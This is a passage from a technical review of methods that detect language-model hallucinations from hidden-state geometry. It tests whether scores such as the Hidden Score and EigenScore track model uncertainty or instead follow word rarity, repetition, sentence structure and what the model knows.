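The gain is too large to come only from aligning the three subjects' scores. For these small errors the raw Hidden Score reaches 0.88 on multiplication, 0.66 on history and 0.51 on counting, so alignment alone would probably have left the pooled figure near 0.7. The rest must come from removing differences between questions within a subject, and Yeats and colleagues found that normalisation narrows the scores within each subject. The method can be used without knowing what causes those differences. In *Does Representation Matter?*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) found that medical prompts fall into two groups, with high and low matrix entropy at the middle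 layers, and that neither length nor difficulty explained the split. A perturbed copy would normally share whatever puts its original in one of the groups.

Normalisation also turns the Hidden Score into a test of whether the stated answer produces less volume than nearby alternatives, so a text with a very large spread can still pass if the copies containing those alternatives spread even more. This is closer to testing which candidate answer the model favours, which we can measure more directly by comparing the model's next-token probabilities for 2438 and 2439 in the same sentence. Yeats and colleagues don't report that comparison, so we can't tell whether the geometry adds anything to it.

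### What the repair needs

The repair requires a person or another program to locate the answer. This is trivial in a template, and Yeats and colleagues suggest using an auxiliary language model for ordinary text. Scoring one response takes only seven passes through the model and no sampling, but a paragraph may contain a dozen claims, each of which would need its own set of copies.

Plausible alternatives are harder to find when the answer isn't a number. Adding 2 to a number always gives another number, but no comparable operation exists for the name of a singer or the reason for a war. Any answer of the right type would look good beside an absurd substitute. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares a model's hidden states for its own answer with those for an alternative, on tasks that include trivia. It takes the alternatives from the benchmarks, but a user's new question has no benchmark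 to supply one.

The choice of copies may also have helped here. Every small counting error is off by exactly 1, so the correct count is always among the six copies. The correct answer is also among the copies for about three-fifths of the small history errors and a third of the small multiplication errors. The method doesn't seem to need this, because plots for the larger errors also show good separation in the later layers, but Yeats and colleagues give normalised AUROCs only for the smallest errors.

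### How far the results carry

All of these figures come from one model with 8 billion parameters, but from different layers. On the pooled set, the Hidden Score is best at layer 30 for wrong numbers, 14 for "not", 0 for irrelevant answers and 12 for truncated ones (counting from 0), so no single layer would reproduce all of these figures. The template also matters because it makes every correct answer include a verbatim quotation and keeps each response to one sentence, so an edit affects a much larger share of the text than it would in a paragraph. Yeats and colleagues did not vary word rarity or sentence structure.

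The most serious limit is that the wrong answers were made with random offsets. When a model gets a product wrong, it usually writes a number it gave a high probability. A random offset mostly produces numbers the model would hardly ever write, and the scores may reflect that improbability. The difference could be decisive under normalisation. If a model mistakenly prefers 2448 to 2438, the text with 2448 may well have a smaller volume than its neighbours, and f* would be negative, as it is for a correct answer.

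No one seems to have tested perturbation normalisation on a model's own errors. The closest work is *PARALLAX* (2026), which trains a classifier on the difference between the hidden states of a response and those of a corrupted copy, and tests it on RAGTruth and TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B. When the corruption changes only numbers, the classifier scores 0.53 and 0.65 (apparently AUROCs). Adding three other kinds of corruption, such as swapped names and flipped negations, raises the scores to 0.57 and 0.71. These low scores don't refute the 0.96, because *PARALLAX* uses a trained classifier rather than a standardised Hidden Score, and most errors in those datasets are not numerical. But they suggest that comparing a text with altered copies of itself is much less effective when the text is not a template.

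## Do the scores respond to rare words, repetition and sentence structure?

Yeats and colleagues showed that the subject of a text and the number of times it repeats itself can move the scores more than a wrong number does. They left the rarity of the words and the structure of the sentences alone. The rival explanation covers these too, and it makes two claims:

1. Some property of a text, such as rare names, widens the spread even when the model has no doubt about the content.
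2. Wrong answers have that property more often than right answers do.

A detector that doesn't measure uncertainty can reach an AUROC above 0.5 only if both claims hold. If the second claim were reversed, the AUROC would fall below 0.5.

The second claim is not obvious. An invented person or book will often have an unfamiliar name, but a misconception often replaces an unfamiliar name with a familiar one. Srey and colleagues' example sentence places Praia in Portugal instead of Cape Verde, and the altered passage about the dinosaur fossil swaps Allosaurus for the better-known Tyrannosaurus. In such cases the correct answer contains the rarer word, so a score that rose with rarity would flag it. None of the hallucination studies discussed so far reports how common the words in its right and wrong answers are, so we don't know which pattern occurs more often in their test sets.

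### Rare words

Before its first layer, a model has one fixed vector for each token, whatever the context. Older systems used only these static vectors, and researchers have studied them for longer than context-dependent ones. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) collects several earlier findings about them. The length of a word's vector correlates with its frequency, a classifier can use the vector to separate common words from rare ones, and plots suggest that the directions in which the vectors vary most encode frequency.

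If hidden states inherit this pattern, rarity can affect the scores through a vector's length or direction. Doubling the length of one token's vector doubles its distance from the span of the earlier vectors. This adds log 4, or 1.39, to the sum in the Hidden Score, which raises the score of a 20-token text by 0.07. Matrix entropy can fall instead. Two unit vectors at right angles have a matrix entropy of 0.69 and a Hidden Score of 0. If one of them doubles in length, the Hidden Score rises to 0.69, but the entropy falls to 0.50 because the longer vector now dominates. A text that mixes common and rare words would also vary along the frequency direction, unlike a text made only of common words.

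Evidence on vectors that do depend on context points partly the other way. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) studied BERT, an older model that learns by filling in hidden words and so reads the context on both sides. They collected each word's vectors from ten different sentences and measured the radius of the smallest ball that enclosed them. Over 500 words, this radius had a correlation of 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so the vectors of common words tended to vary more across contexts than those of rare words.

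They also trained simple classifiers to name the word behind a vector, choosing among 1,000 words at a time. The error rate was 40 per cent for words that occurred more than 10 million times in BERT's training text and 3 per cent for words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times. A rare word's vector is therefore easy to tell apart from other words' vectors. When the word first appears in a text, its vector may well lie far from the span of the earlier vectors and add a lot of volume. When the word appears again, it should add little, because its second vector will resemble the first. A common word such as "of" could keep adding some volume each time. A passage that uses one rare name ten times could therefore have a lower Hidden Score than a passage with ten different common nouns.

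For EigenScore the tight clusters of rare words matter more, because they affect the cosines between sampled answers. Zhou and colleagues compared cosines in BERT with people's judgements of how similar two words are in context. Cosines tended to overstate the similarity of words whose representations fit in a small ball and to understate that of words that need a large one. On a ten-point scale, "alcohol" and "chemistry" came out at 5.8 where people gave 3.6, and "eliminate" and "out" at 0.76 where people gave 4.4. If the same happens in a generative model, two conflicting answers that are both obscure names would look closer together than two that are common words, and EigenScore would understate the model's indecision on the questions where it is least likely to know the answer. The size of the ball explained this error better than frequency did, though, and the correlation with frequency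 was only between 0.10 and 0.20.

Rare words also tend to break into more tokens. BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens includes the names of 46 of the 67 British cities with more than 100,000 people, but only 2 of the 92 Nigerian cities of that size, and BERT splits the other names into pieces. A sentence about Nigeria is therefore likely to have more tokens than a sentence of the same length about Britain, and the number of tokens sets the upper limit of both the D-Score and matrix entropy. Newer models have larger vocabularies, which should reduce this difference but not remove it.

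The nearest thing to an experiment on rarity in generative models comes from Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*. They took the hidden state of the last token of each text in a dataset and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the resulting cloud, meaning the number of independent directions in which it varies locally. They then altered a set of Wikipedia text in three ways:

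- They shuffled the tokens within each text, which keeps every word and its frequency but destroys the grammar.
- They replaced every token with another according to a fixed random code, so that one token always became the same other token. This keeps the pattern of repeats but turns many common words into rare ones.
- They replaced every token at random.

All three changes raised the dimension, but shuffling raised it only a little. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni conclude that the words themselves account for more of the structure that models exploit than the syntax does. The fixed code is the closest of the three to a test of rarity, because it preserves the number of different tokens and how evenly they are used. But it also turns the text into nonsense and raises its perplexity, so we can't tell whether the dimension rose because the tokens were rare or because the model could no longer predict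 them.

Skean and colleagues report that random tokens raise matrix entropy mainly in the first few layers of Pythia 410M, while the deeper layers are more robust. In related work, Skean and colleagues fed prompts of 512 random tokens to Pythia at successive stages of its training. Matrix entropy was level across the layers at first, but as training continued, the model increasingly compressed the prompts near its final layers. A score from a late layer may therefore respond much less to strange words than a score from an early one. Drawing tokens evenly from the vocabulary simultaneously makes most tokens rare, makes repeats unlikely and removes all grammar.

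### Repetition and variety of words

A simple model shows how much of a spread score could come from token counts alone. In this model, context has no effect on a token's vector, and the vectors of different tokens are at right angles. This is the ideal case for semantic entropy, with tokens in place of answers. Matrix entropy then equals the Shannon entropy of the text's token counts, and the D-Score, with a large enough τ, equals the number of different tokens.

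"The cat saw the dog and the dog ran" has nine words, six of them different. In this simple model, its matrix entropy is 1.68 and its D-Score is 6. A sentence of nine different words would score 2.20 and 9. These scores don't depend on whether the sentence is true or on anything the language model has learned.

Real hidden states differ from the simple model because context changes each vector, and the difference grows with depth. Repetitive prompts have lower matrix entropy in the middle layers, and Skean and colleagues suggest that this is because the language model detects the pattern there and discards the redundancy. The simple model therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly but leaves out the network's amplification of it. Skean and colleagues also found that matrix entropy grows much more slowly with prompt length once they correct for length, since each extra token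 adds less that is new.

Word counts also matter across whole datasets. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found that a dataset's intrinsic dimension in OPT-6.7B had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the size of its vocabulary and 0.44 with the entropy of its word counts. Neither average text length nor the total number of tokens predicted it significantly. Perplexity also predicted the dimension, but vocabulary size and word-count entropy did not correlate positively with perplexity. Lexical variety and unpredictability thus influence geometry separately, and a wide spread could come from either.

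In a hallucination test, the effect of word variety could be positive or negative. A hallucinated answer may use more different words than a correct one because it invents a string of new details, or fewer because it keeps returning to the same false claim, as Lu and colleagues noticed in some long chains of reasoning.

### Sentence structure

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested syntax with pairs of sentences that have nearly the same words. For each set of sentences, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's hidden states in six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

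The first set joins four short clauses with either "and", which lists four things that people are doing, or "that", which puts each clause inside the one before it. The two versions differ only in the joining word, but from roughly the middle layers on, the nested sentences had a clearly higher dimension in all six models.

The second set compares "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" with "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". People find the second version harder because the relative clause separates the subject from its verb. The harder version had the higher dimension up to the layers where dimension peaks for ordinary text. After the peak, the two curves merged, and in four of the six models the easier version then had the higher dimension. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this is because they measure only the last token, which in the easier version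 is part of the nested relative clause.

The third set concerns ambiguity. In "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", either woman could have given birth. Only the mother could have given birth if "boy" replaces "friend". The ambiguous sentences tended to have a slightly higher dimension. This could link spread to indecision, but only to indecision about how to read a sentence, not about whether it is true.

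Answers to factual questions also differ in structure. A model may reply with a bare name, a full sentence, or a claim introduced by "some historians believe that", which adds a subordinate clause. If nesting widens the spread of hidden states, some of the effect of hedging would come from its grammar. The reversal in the second set matters for detectors because researchers often choose the layer with the best AUROC. The same structural difference between right and wrong answers could raise a score at one layer and lower it at another, and researchers would pick whichever layer suited the data. EigenScore also relies on the last token, so it may be sensitive to where an answer ends. None of these studies varies punctuation or list layout, so the effect of either on spread is unknown.

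Baroni and colleagues measure intrinsic dimension, whereas the hallucination scores use a log-determinant or a matrix entropy, which count or weigh the perpendicular directions in which points extend. Points along a curved line have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number fixes a position on the line, yet they extend in two or more perpendicular directions. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured both quantities on the same sentences and found that they respond to different things.

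Their sentences follow a fixed 17-word pattern with 12 open slots, each filled from a list of 50 words. In one dataset they fill every slot independently. In others they tie two, three or four neighbouring slots together, so their words always occur in the same combinations. Every word is equally common in all the datasets, and only the number of free choices changes, from 12 down to 3. They also make a shuffled copy of each dataset. They measure surface variety with gzip, a file-compression program that shortens a file by exploiting repeated strings, without using a language model.

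Linear dimension is the number of perpendicular directions needed to cover 99 per cent of the variance. Its rank correlation with the size of the compressed file was between 0.86 and 1.0 in seven of the nine models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. One of the two exceptions, the 160-million-parameter Pythia, had a correlation of −0.50. Intrinsic dimension showed no reliable correlation with file size. The high correlations are less impressive than they look because they come from only eight datasets, which differ in two designed ways. But linear dimension already followed surface variety at the start of Pythia's training, before the model had learned any facts, so that part of the effect can't reflect doubt about them.

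Shuffling shows how far the answer depends on the measure, even though it leaves word frequencies unchanged.

| Study | Vectors | Measure | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Tokens of one long text | Intrinsic dimension | Rises |
| Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni | Last tokens of many texts | Intrinsic dimension | Rises slightly |
| Lee and colleagues | Last tokens of many sentences | Intrinsic dimension | Falls sharply |
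| Lee and colleagues | Last tokens of many sentences | Linear dimension | Rises |

The results in the second and third rows conflict, though both concern the same kind of vectors. The two studies used different models, texts and estimators of dimension, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. EigenScore is closest to the method in the fourth row, because it applies a linear measure to last tokens. No study in the table applies a linear measure to the tokens of a single text, as the Hidden Score and the D-Score do.

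### Rarity is not surprisal

A word's rarity is how rarely it occurs in the language overall, while its surprisal depends on the text before it. A rare word can therefore have low surprisal, and a common word can have high surprisal.

| After "The capital of Burkina Faso is" | Frequency in the language | Surprisal for a model that knows the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ouagadougou | Low | Low |
| Paris | High | High |

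A score that tracked word rarity would rate the true sentence as more suspicious. A score that tracked surprisal would flag the false one, but only if the model had learned the fact. If it had not, "Ouagadougou" could be the more surprising word.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that, within single texts, average surprisal correlates with intrinsic dimension even in the early layers, long before the model computes any probabilities. They attribute this to the strong correlation between a text's dimension in the inner layers and in the last layer. The effect of shuffling also grew gradually as they shuffled smaller blocks of tokens. Word counts cannot explain that result, because shuffling does not change them.

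Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni report rank correlations between dimension and perplexity across datasets of 0.66, 0.49 and 0.51 for OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They tried twelve estimators of dimension, nine of which produced sensible results. The estimator based on principal components, which is the most similar to the eigenvalue scores, was among the worst at predicting perplexity.

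One of the simplified cases that Viswanathan and colleagues use to explain the link has an exact solution. If a model chooses among D possible next words, and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely, then the average entropy of its prediction is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D − 1

which is 1.93 nats for ten words and 4.19 for a hundred, and grows roughly as log D. More dimensions therefore mean more uncertainty. The assumption that all divisions are equally likely does most of the work here. A model could instead give 99 per cent of the probability to one of a hundred words each time, and to a different one at each position. Its raw scores would still vary in about a hundred directions, but the entropy of each prediction would be only 0.10. A fluent, well-informed text is closer to this second case, with each word nearly certain and unlike the one before.

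In Llama-3-8B, the correlation between the dimension of the raw scores and the average entropy of the predictions was 0.6, so entropy accounts for about a third of the variation in the logarithm of the dimension (0.6² = 0.36). The correlation alone doesn't show whether the rest contains information about errors that entropy lacks or only reflects vocabulary, syntax and noise in the estimate.

### If the scores do follow surprisal

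A defender of spread scores can reply that surprisal is a form of model uncertainty, so a score that follows surprisal still tracks uncertainty. This fairly answers the objection that the scores respond only to the surface of the text. Surprisal depends on what the model has learned, so a false statement that contradicts what it has learned should have high surprisal.

However, this uncertainty includes uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A model can split its probability between "large" and "big" when either word would state the same fact, and surprisal reflects both kinds of uncertainty. Surprisal and entropy can also differ in teacher-forced text. Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions were before it reached a word, while surprisal measures how improbable the actual word was under those predictions. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to the right answer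 but the text contains a wrong one, entropy is low and surprisal is high.

The reply also raises the standard for the scores. Perplexity takes almost no extra compute, so if the Hidden Score or EigenScore merely tracks surprisal, there is little reason to prefer it.

Plain perplexity is also no longer the best competitor that needs little computation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the entropy of the prediction at each token of an answer, but combines the average with the maximum. The maximum can distinguish answers that have the same average. A 20-token answer with an entropy of 3.0 at one token and 0.1 at the rest has an average of 0.245, the same as an answer with 0.245 throughout, but only the first has a token where the model was very uncertain. The method converts both numbers to positions on a reference distribution, so that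 scores are comparable between models and tasks. In tests on eight question-answering benchmarks with ten models, it detected hallucinations better than any other single-pass method that uses only the model's output probabilities, and the difference from methods that sample several answers was not statistically significant. A score like EigenScore therefore has to beat this method to justify the extra computation of sampling several answers.

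Viswanathan and colleagues compared geometry with entropy directly, though on a different task. They trained simple classifiers to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using either the intrinsic dimension or the average entropy at each layer of Llama-3-8B.

| Set of prompts (500 to 1,000 tokens) | Accuracy with entropy | Accuracy with dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Jailbreak | 0.65 | 0.92 |
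| Attack | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Dimension did better than entropy on only one set, though by a wide margin. On prompts of 100 to 200 tokens from that set, entropy reached 0.94 and dimension 0.60. The dimension estimates are only reliable from about 500 tokens, far more than most factual answers contain. So entropy was the safer choice overall, and dimension may have added something in one case.

The evidence on the hallucination scores is thinner and mixed. The Hidden Score beat perplexity at detecting FAVA's invented statements but not its altered passages, and the information it adds to surprisal could still come from how unusual invented names are.

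### How to separate the explanations

One way to find out is to take a large set of answers labelled right or wrong and run a regression that predicts the label from the spread score together with word rarity, repetition and sentence structure.

The first regression includes only properties of the text, such as average word frequency, number of tokens, share of distinct words, clause depth and subject. If the spread score no longer helps to predict errors, the rival explanation, that the score reflects these properties, is right for that dataset. The second regression adds perplexity and the largest entropy in the answer. If the score helps in the first regression but not in the second, it measures a real kind of uncertainty that perplexity and entropy already capture with less computation. The second regression alone could mislead, because uncertainty may cause both wide spread and high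 perplexity, and controlling for perplexity would then hide a real link between spread and uncertainty.

A spread score can predict error on its own without adding anything to the other predictors. If surprisal correlates at 0.5 with error, and spread correlates at 0.6 with surprisal, we would expect a correlation of 0.3 between spread and error even if spread carried no further information. Tests should therefore measure how much adding the spread score to the other predictors improves AUROC on new questions, as well as the score's AUROC alone.

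A regression can control only for what researchers think of measuring. Researchers can instead take two facts of the same kind and swap their answers, so that the true pair and the false pair contain exactly the same words in the same structure. For example, the true pair could be "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Peru is Lima", and the false pair "The capital of France is Lima" and "The capital of Peru is Paris". The table gives invented scores for a case in which only rarity matters, with "Peru" and "Lima" each adding 0.2.

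| | Paris | Lima |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | 2.5 (true) | 2.7 (false) |
| The capital of Peru is | 2.7 (false) | 2.9 (true) |

The true and false sentences both average 2.7, so the effect of rarity cancels. Without the pairing, a detector with a threshold of 2.8 would flag the correct sentence about Peru and pass both false ones. If the model's doubt also raised the score of each false sentence by 0.1, their average would be 2.8, and the 0.1 difference would be the part of the score that depends on how the answer fits the question.

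The two answers must have the same number of tokens, because the Hidden Score divides by the length of the text. Researchers should run the exchange separately for common and rare names, in case rarity changes the size of the difference. They could then check whether the difference in spread still predicts which sentence is false after accounting for the difference in surprisal.

Yeats and colleagues came closest to this design, since their right and wrong answers differ only in a number, but they didn't record the frequency or surprisal of the numbers. No study discussed here runs either test on EigenScore, the Hidden Score or the D-Score, and Raimondi and colleagues have not measured how much complex text raises the D-Score. The evidence about length and repetition comes directly from the Hidden Score and matrix entropy. The evidence that rare words and syntax affect the scores still comes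 from related measures, mostly intrinsic dimension, usually computed over the last tokens of many texts instead of the tokens of one.

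## Do the scores depend on what the model knows?

Yeats and colleagues changed the text and kept the model the same. The reverse experiment gives the same text to two models that have learned different things. Rare words, length and sentence structure then can't explain a difference in the score, because both models process the same tokens. If the score measures uncertainty, it should change with what the model has learned.

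### Changing the knowledge and keeping the text

Researchers could run this test by teaching two copies of a model different invented facts. They could train one copy on documents that place the river Orra in the town of Velden, and the other on the same documents with the river Lumm in place of the Orra. Both copies would then process the same two sentences. The scores in this table are invented.

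| Sentence | Copy that learned "Orra" | Copy that learned "Lumm" |
|---|---|---|
| "The river in Velden is the Orra" | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| "The river in Velden is the Lumm" | 2.8 | 2.6 |

In this example, the word "Lumm" adds 0.1 to the score wherever it appears, and a clash with what the copy has learned adds 0.2. If only the wording mattered, the second sentence would score 0.1 higher in both copies, but it scores higher in one copy and lower in the other. The two clashing sentences average 2.75 and the two matching ones 2.55, a difference equal to the 0.2 that a clash adds. Comparing sentences within each copy also cancels any change that training makes to the overall length of the hidden states. The test sentences should use wording that the training documents did not contain, or the score might only reflect a memorised phrase.

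To test EigenScore, researchers would ask each trained copy the question ten times and compare the answers with those of an untrained copy. The score should fall in both trained copies, which would show that it depends on what the model has learned. But the score would fall just as far if the learned fact were false, for the same reason that EigenScore misses consistently wrong answers.

No study discussed here applies this test to a spread score. The closest evidence comes from experiments that change the model that wrote the text, the model that processes it, or the information in the prompt.

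### Other models' summaries

Sriramanan and colleagues varied which model wrote the text by using news summaries from several models in the RAGTruth dataset. Llama-2-7B processed all the summaries, including its own, by teacher forcing. The table gives AUROCs multiplied by 100, as in the rest of this section. We can infer the class sizes from the reported detection rates (3.7 per cent, for example, is one summary in 27) and use them to approximate the standard errors.

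| Writer of the summaries | Summaries per class | Hidden Score | Standard error | Perplexity | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B itself | 221 | 54.1 | 2.7 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 193 | 53.7 | 2.9 | 52.1 | 55.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 145 | 59.7 | 3.3 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 101 | 59.3 | 4.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 61.9 | 7.7 | 52.1 | 63.5 |

If the Hidden Score measured the writing model's uncertainty, it should work best when Llama-2-7B reads its own summaries, because those are the only ones for which teacher forcing reproduces the hidden states that produced the text. But the score detected GPT-4's errors better than Llama-2-7B's. It did about equally badly on summaries from the two 7B models, including Llama-2-7B, and better on those from all three larger models. What it detects seems to depend more on the kind of text than on whether Llama-2-7B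 wrote it.

These figures are too uncertain to settle the question. The gap between Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-7B is 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.3, and the gap for GPT-4 is 7.8 points, with a standard error of about 8. AUROC also compares a writer's flawed summaries with the same writer's correct ones, and the two groups may differ in length or style more for some writers than for others.

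Perplexity on Llama-2-7B's own summaries measures a kind of writer uncertainty, because it is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. But it does little better on those summaries (53.7) than on the other models' summaries combined (53.3), so the Hidden Score is not the only measure that lacks an advantage on the model's own text. The errors in these summaries may have had little to do with the model's uncertainty when it wrote them.

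The errors also concern an article in the prompt, so Llama-2-7B doesn't need more knowledge than GPT-4 to detect that a summary contradicts the article. It may even be worse at detecting its own mistakes, because it gave them a fairly high probability when it wrote them. A score based on a model's judgement could therefore work better on other models' errors than on the model's own.

### Errors by the reader's own lights

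Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, shows how much a model's own judgement of an answer can matter to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. Four open models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each mathematics or film question eight times. When a question had both right and wrong answers, Lu kept one of each and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The informative cases are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted.

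Probes fitted to separate right answers from wrong ones usually ranked wrong answers the model accepted above right answers it rejected. When Lu fitted a probe on one subject and tested it on the other, the probe's scores followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons, even though it was fitted using only correctness labels. The test cases were deliberately selected conflicts on which the model's yes or no was confident, so they don't show how often judgement and truth differ in ordinary use. But they show that a detector can appear to recognise correctness when it is tracking what the reading model accepts.

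Raimondi and colleagues used such judgements to test the D-Score on recognised errors, and its performance clearly improved for only one of three models.

If detection relied on what the reader had learned, larger readers should usually do better. Singh (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, trained classifiers on 18 internal features of seven readers, using 72,135 examples from five datasets. The largest reader was 18 times the size of the smallest, but their AUROCs differed by only 2.3 points, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on RAGTruth. The features include attention to a source document, so detection may depend mostly on comparing two texts, which a small model can do. The result is weaker evidence about questions that a model must answer from memory.

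*Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses the hidden states of a separate observer model to detect RAGTruth errors by six writer models, but the results for individual writers are again uncertain. Each writer has 450 responses, only 42 of them hallucinated in one case, and the confidence intervals span up to 13 points. The study does not train a probe on any writer's own hidden states, so it can't show how much information the observer misses.

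### The same question in different models

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test of changed knowledge, because it keeps the question fixed and changes the model that processes it. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Some probes used the target's hidden states at the end of the question, and others used a different model's hidden states for the same question.

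On complete test sets, the target's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over another model's. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so a probe could predict the target's success from signs that another model would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In this test, the target's own states did better on factual questions but not on mathematics. On TriviaQA, the advantage, averaged over layers, was 1.5 to 3.4 points for four models.

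So hidden states contain something specific to what one model has learned, but it is a small part of what a trained probe can use. A spread score is computed without labels that could help isolate that part. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15, so a score that works best in the first few layers is unlikely to reflect the model's memory. The Hidden Score works best on FAVA-Annotation at layers 15 and 20, which are late enough to reflect the model's memory, but layer choice alone can't show that the score does.

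*Ask a Local* (2025) applies the idea to perplexity. It compares a statement's perplexity under a model specialised in a language or subject with its perplexity under models without that specialisation. A false claim about a Spanish king might have low perplexity under most models but high perplexity under one trained on Spanish. The method flags words where the two perplexities differ, and also counts words with high perplexity under all the models. A similar method could compare the Hidden Score in two models if it first put the scores on a common scale.

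Researchers can also supply the knowledge in the prompt. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict from one hidden vector whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. They then asked Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions with and without a passage containing the answer.

| Measure | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26% | 78% |
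| Semantic entropy | 1.84 | 0.50 |

Without the passage, the probe mostly gave a probability of around 0.9 that semantic entropy was high. With the passage, that probability fell, although the probe's training examples had contained no such passages. The experiment changes the prompt as well as the available knowledge, so the added text may have affected the probe in other ways. The same experiment would be a good test of EigenScore, which compares only the answers, but a poor test of the Hidden Score, because the passage's tokens would enter the average. Kossen and colleagues do not report either score.

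### Two kinds of factual error

A model can know a lot about a person and still answer a particular question about them wrongly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of error. In an associated hallucination, the model uses a real association to reach a false answer, as when it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he is strongly linked with. In an unassociated hallucination, the answer hardly depends on the person's name, as when the model says that Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned little, was born in Portland.

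Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To classify each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it was smaller. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Because the cut-off is an average, some correct answers must also fall below it, so the two kinds of error are less distinct than their names suggest.

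They then measured how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs on LLaMA-3-8B. The last row comes from a smaller test in the appendix.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 65 | 91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 58 | 92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 69 | 93 |
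| Probability of the answer | 49 | 86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 48 | 87 |
| Agreement in meaning between five samples | 62 | 84 |

Every detector works much better on unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. Part of the gap could come from how they define the two groups, since they sort errors by attention to the subject and one probe uses that attention. But answer probability and agreement between samples show the same gap without using attention.

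None of the six detectors is a spread score. Agreement between samples is the most similar to EigenScore, because both rely on answers varying from one run to the next. Cheang and colleagues found that the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few candidates for both correct answers and associated errors, but more widely spread for unassociated errors. EigenScore should therefore also detect mainly unassociated errors. The Hidden Score and D-Score are harder to predict from these results. But a probe trained with labels on the last token's hidden state reaches only 69 on associated errors, so a score computed from the same model's hidden states without labels would have to use information the probe missed to do much better.

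A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends on which kinds of error a dataset contains. When both kinds are compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. Agreement between samples would reach about 80 on the full mix of LLaMA-3-8B's errors, of which 16 per cent are associated. On the most popular subjects, 14 per cent of all answers are associated errors and 34 per cent are unassociated ones. If the detector worked as well on each kind there as it does in the full mix, its AUROC would be about 77, and on associated errors alone it would be 62.

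### Familiar names

A subject's popularity is closely tied to what the model has learned. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and divided the subjects into three groups. In the least popular group, 94 per cent of answers were unassociated errors and 5 per cent were correct, compared with 52 per cent correct in the most popular group. Page views alone detect unassociated errors with an AUROC of 87, slightly better than the model's answer probability.

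A detector that does well on such questions is hard to interpret, because rare names and missing knowledge go together and either could explain its success. The invented rivers avoid this problem, since both copies of the model are given the same unfamiliar names and differ only in what they learned about them in training.

Models also seem to represent familiarity internally. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Ferrando and colleagues (2024) on how models encode whether they recognise an entity. In Ashuach and colleagues' own tests, questions reduced to names and nouns kept much of their power to predict correctness on factual tasks. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labelled a question "known" if all of a model's sampled answers were correct and "unknown" if all were wrong. Linear probes distinguished the two with high accuracy, which rose quickly between the early and middle layers.

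The difference between the hidden states of familiar and unfamiliar subjects doesn't clearly support the spread scores. In the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B, the hidden states of subjects that led to unassociated errors were about 5 per cent shorter than those of subjects that led to correct answers. If their directions were the same, each such token would lower the sum in the Hidden Score by about 0.10, so an unfamiliar name would make the text look slightly less suspicious.

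The last tokens of the prompts show a similar pattern. At layer 25, the hidden states for different questions had an average cosine of about 0.5 when the model made an unassociated error, and about 0.2 when it answered correctly or made an associated one. Cheang and colleagues explain that little information about an unfamiliar subject reaches the last token, so the hidden state mostly reflects the question template. Ten vectors of length 1 have an average log eigenvalue of −0.45 when their cosines are 0.5 and −0.10 when they are 0.2, so the vectors spread less when the model has learned less about the subjects. These vectors come from different questions, so the result doesn't contradict EigenScore, but it does show that lack of knowledge doesn't generally widen a set of hidden states.

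### Doubt as a direction

Kossen and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Their probes predict semantic entropy from one hidden vector, with AUROCs of 70 to 95 depending on the model and dataset. The probes do only slightly worse with the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer. At that point there are no alternative answers whose vectors could spread apart, so the information must lie in the single vector's direction or length.

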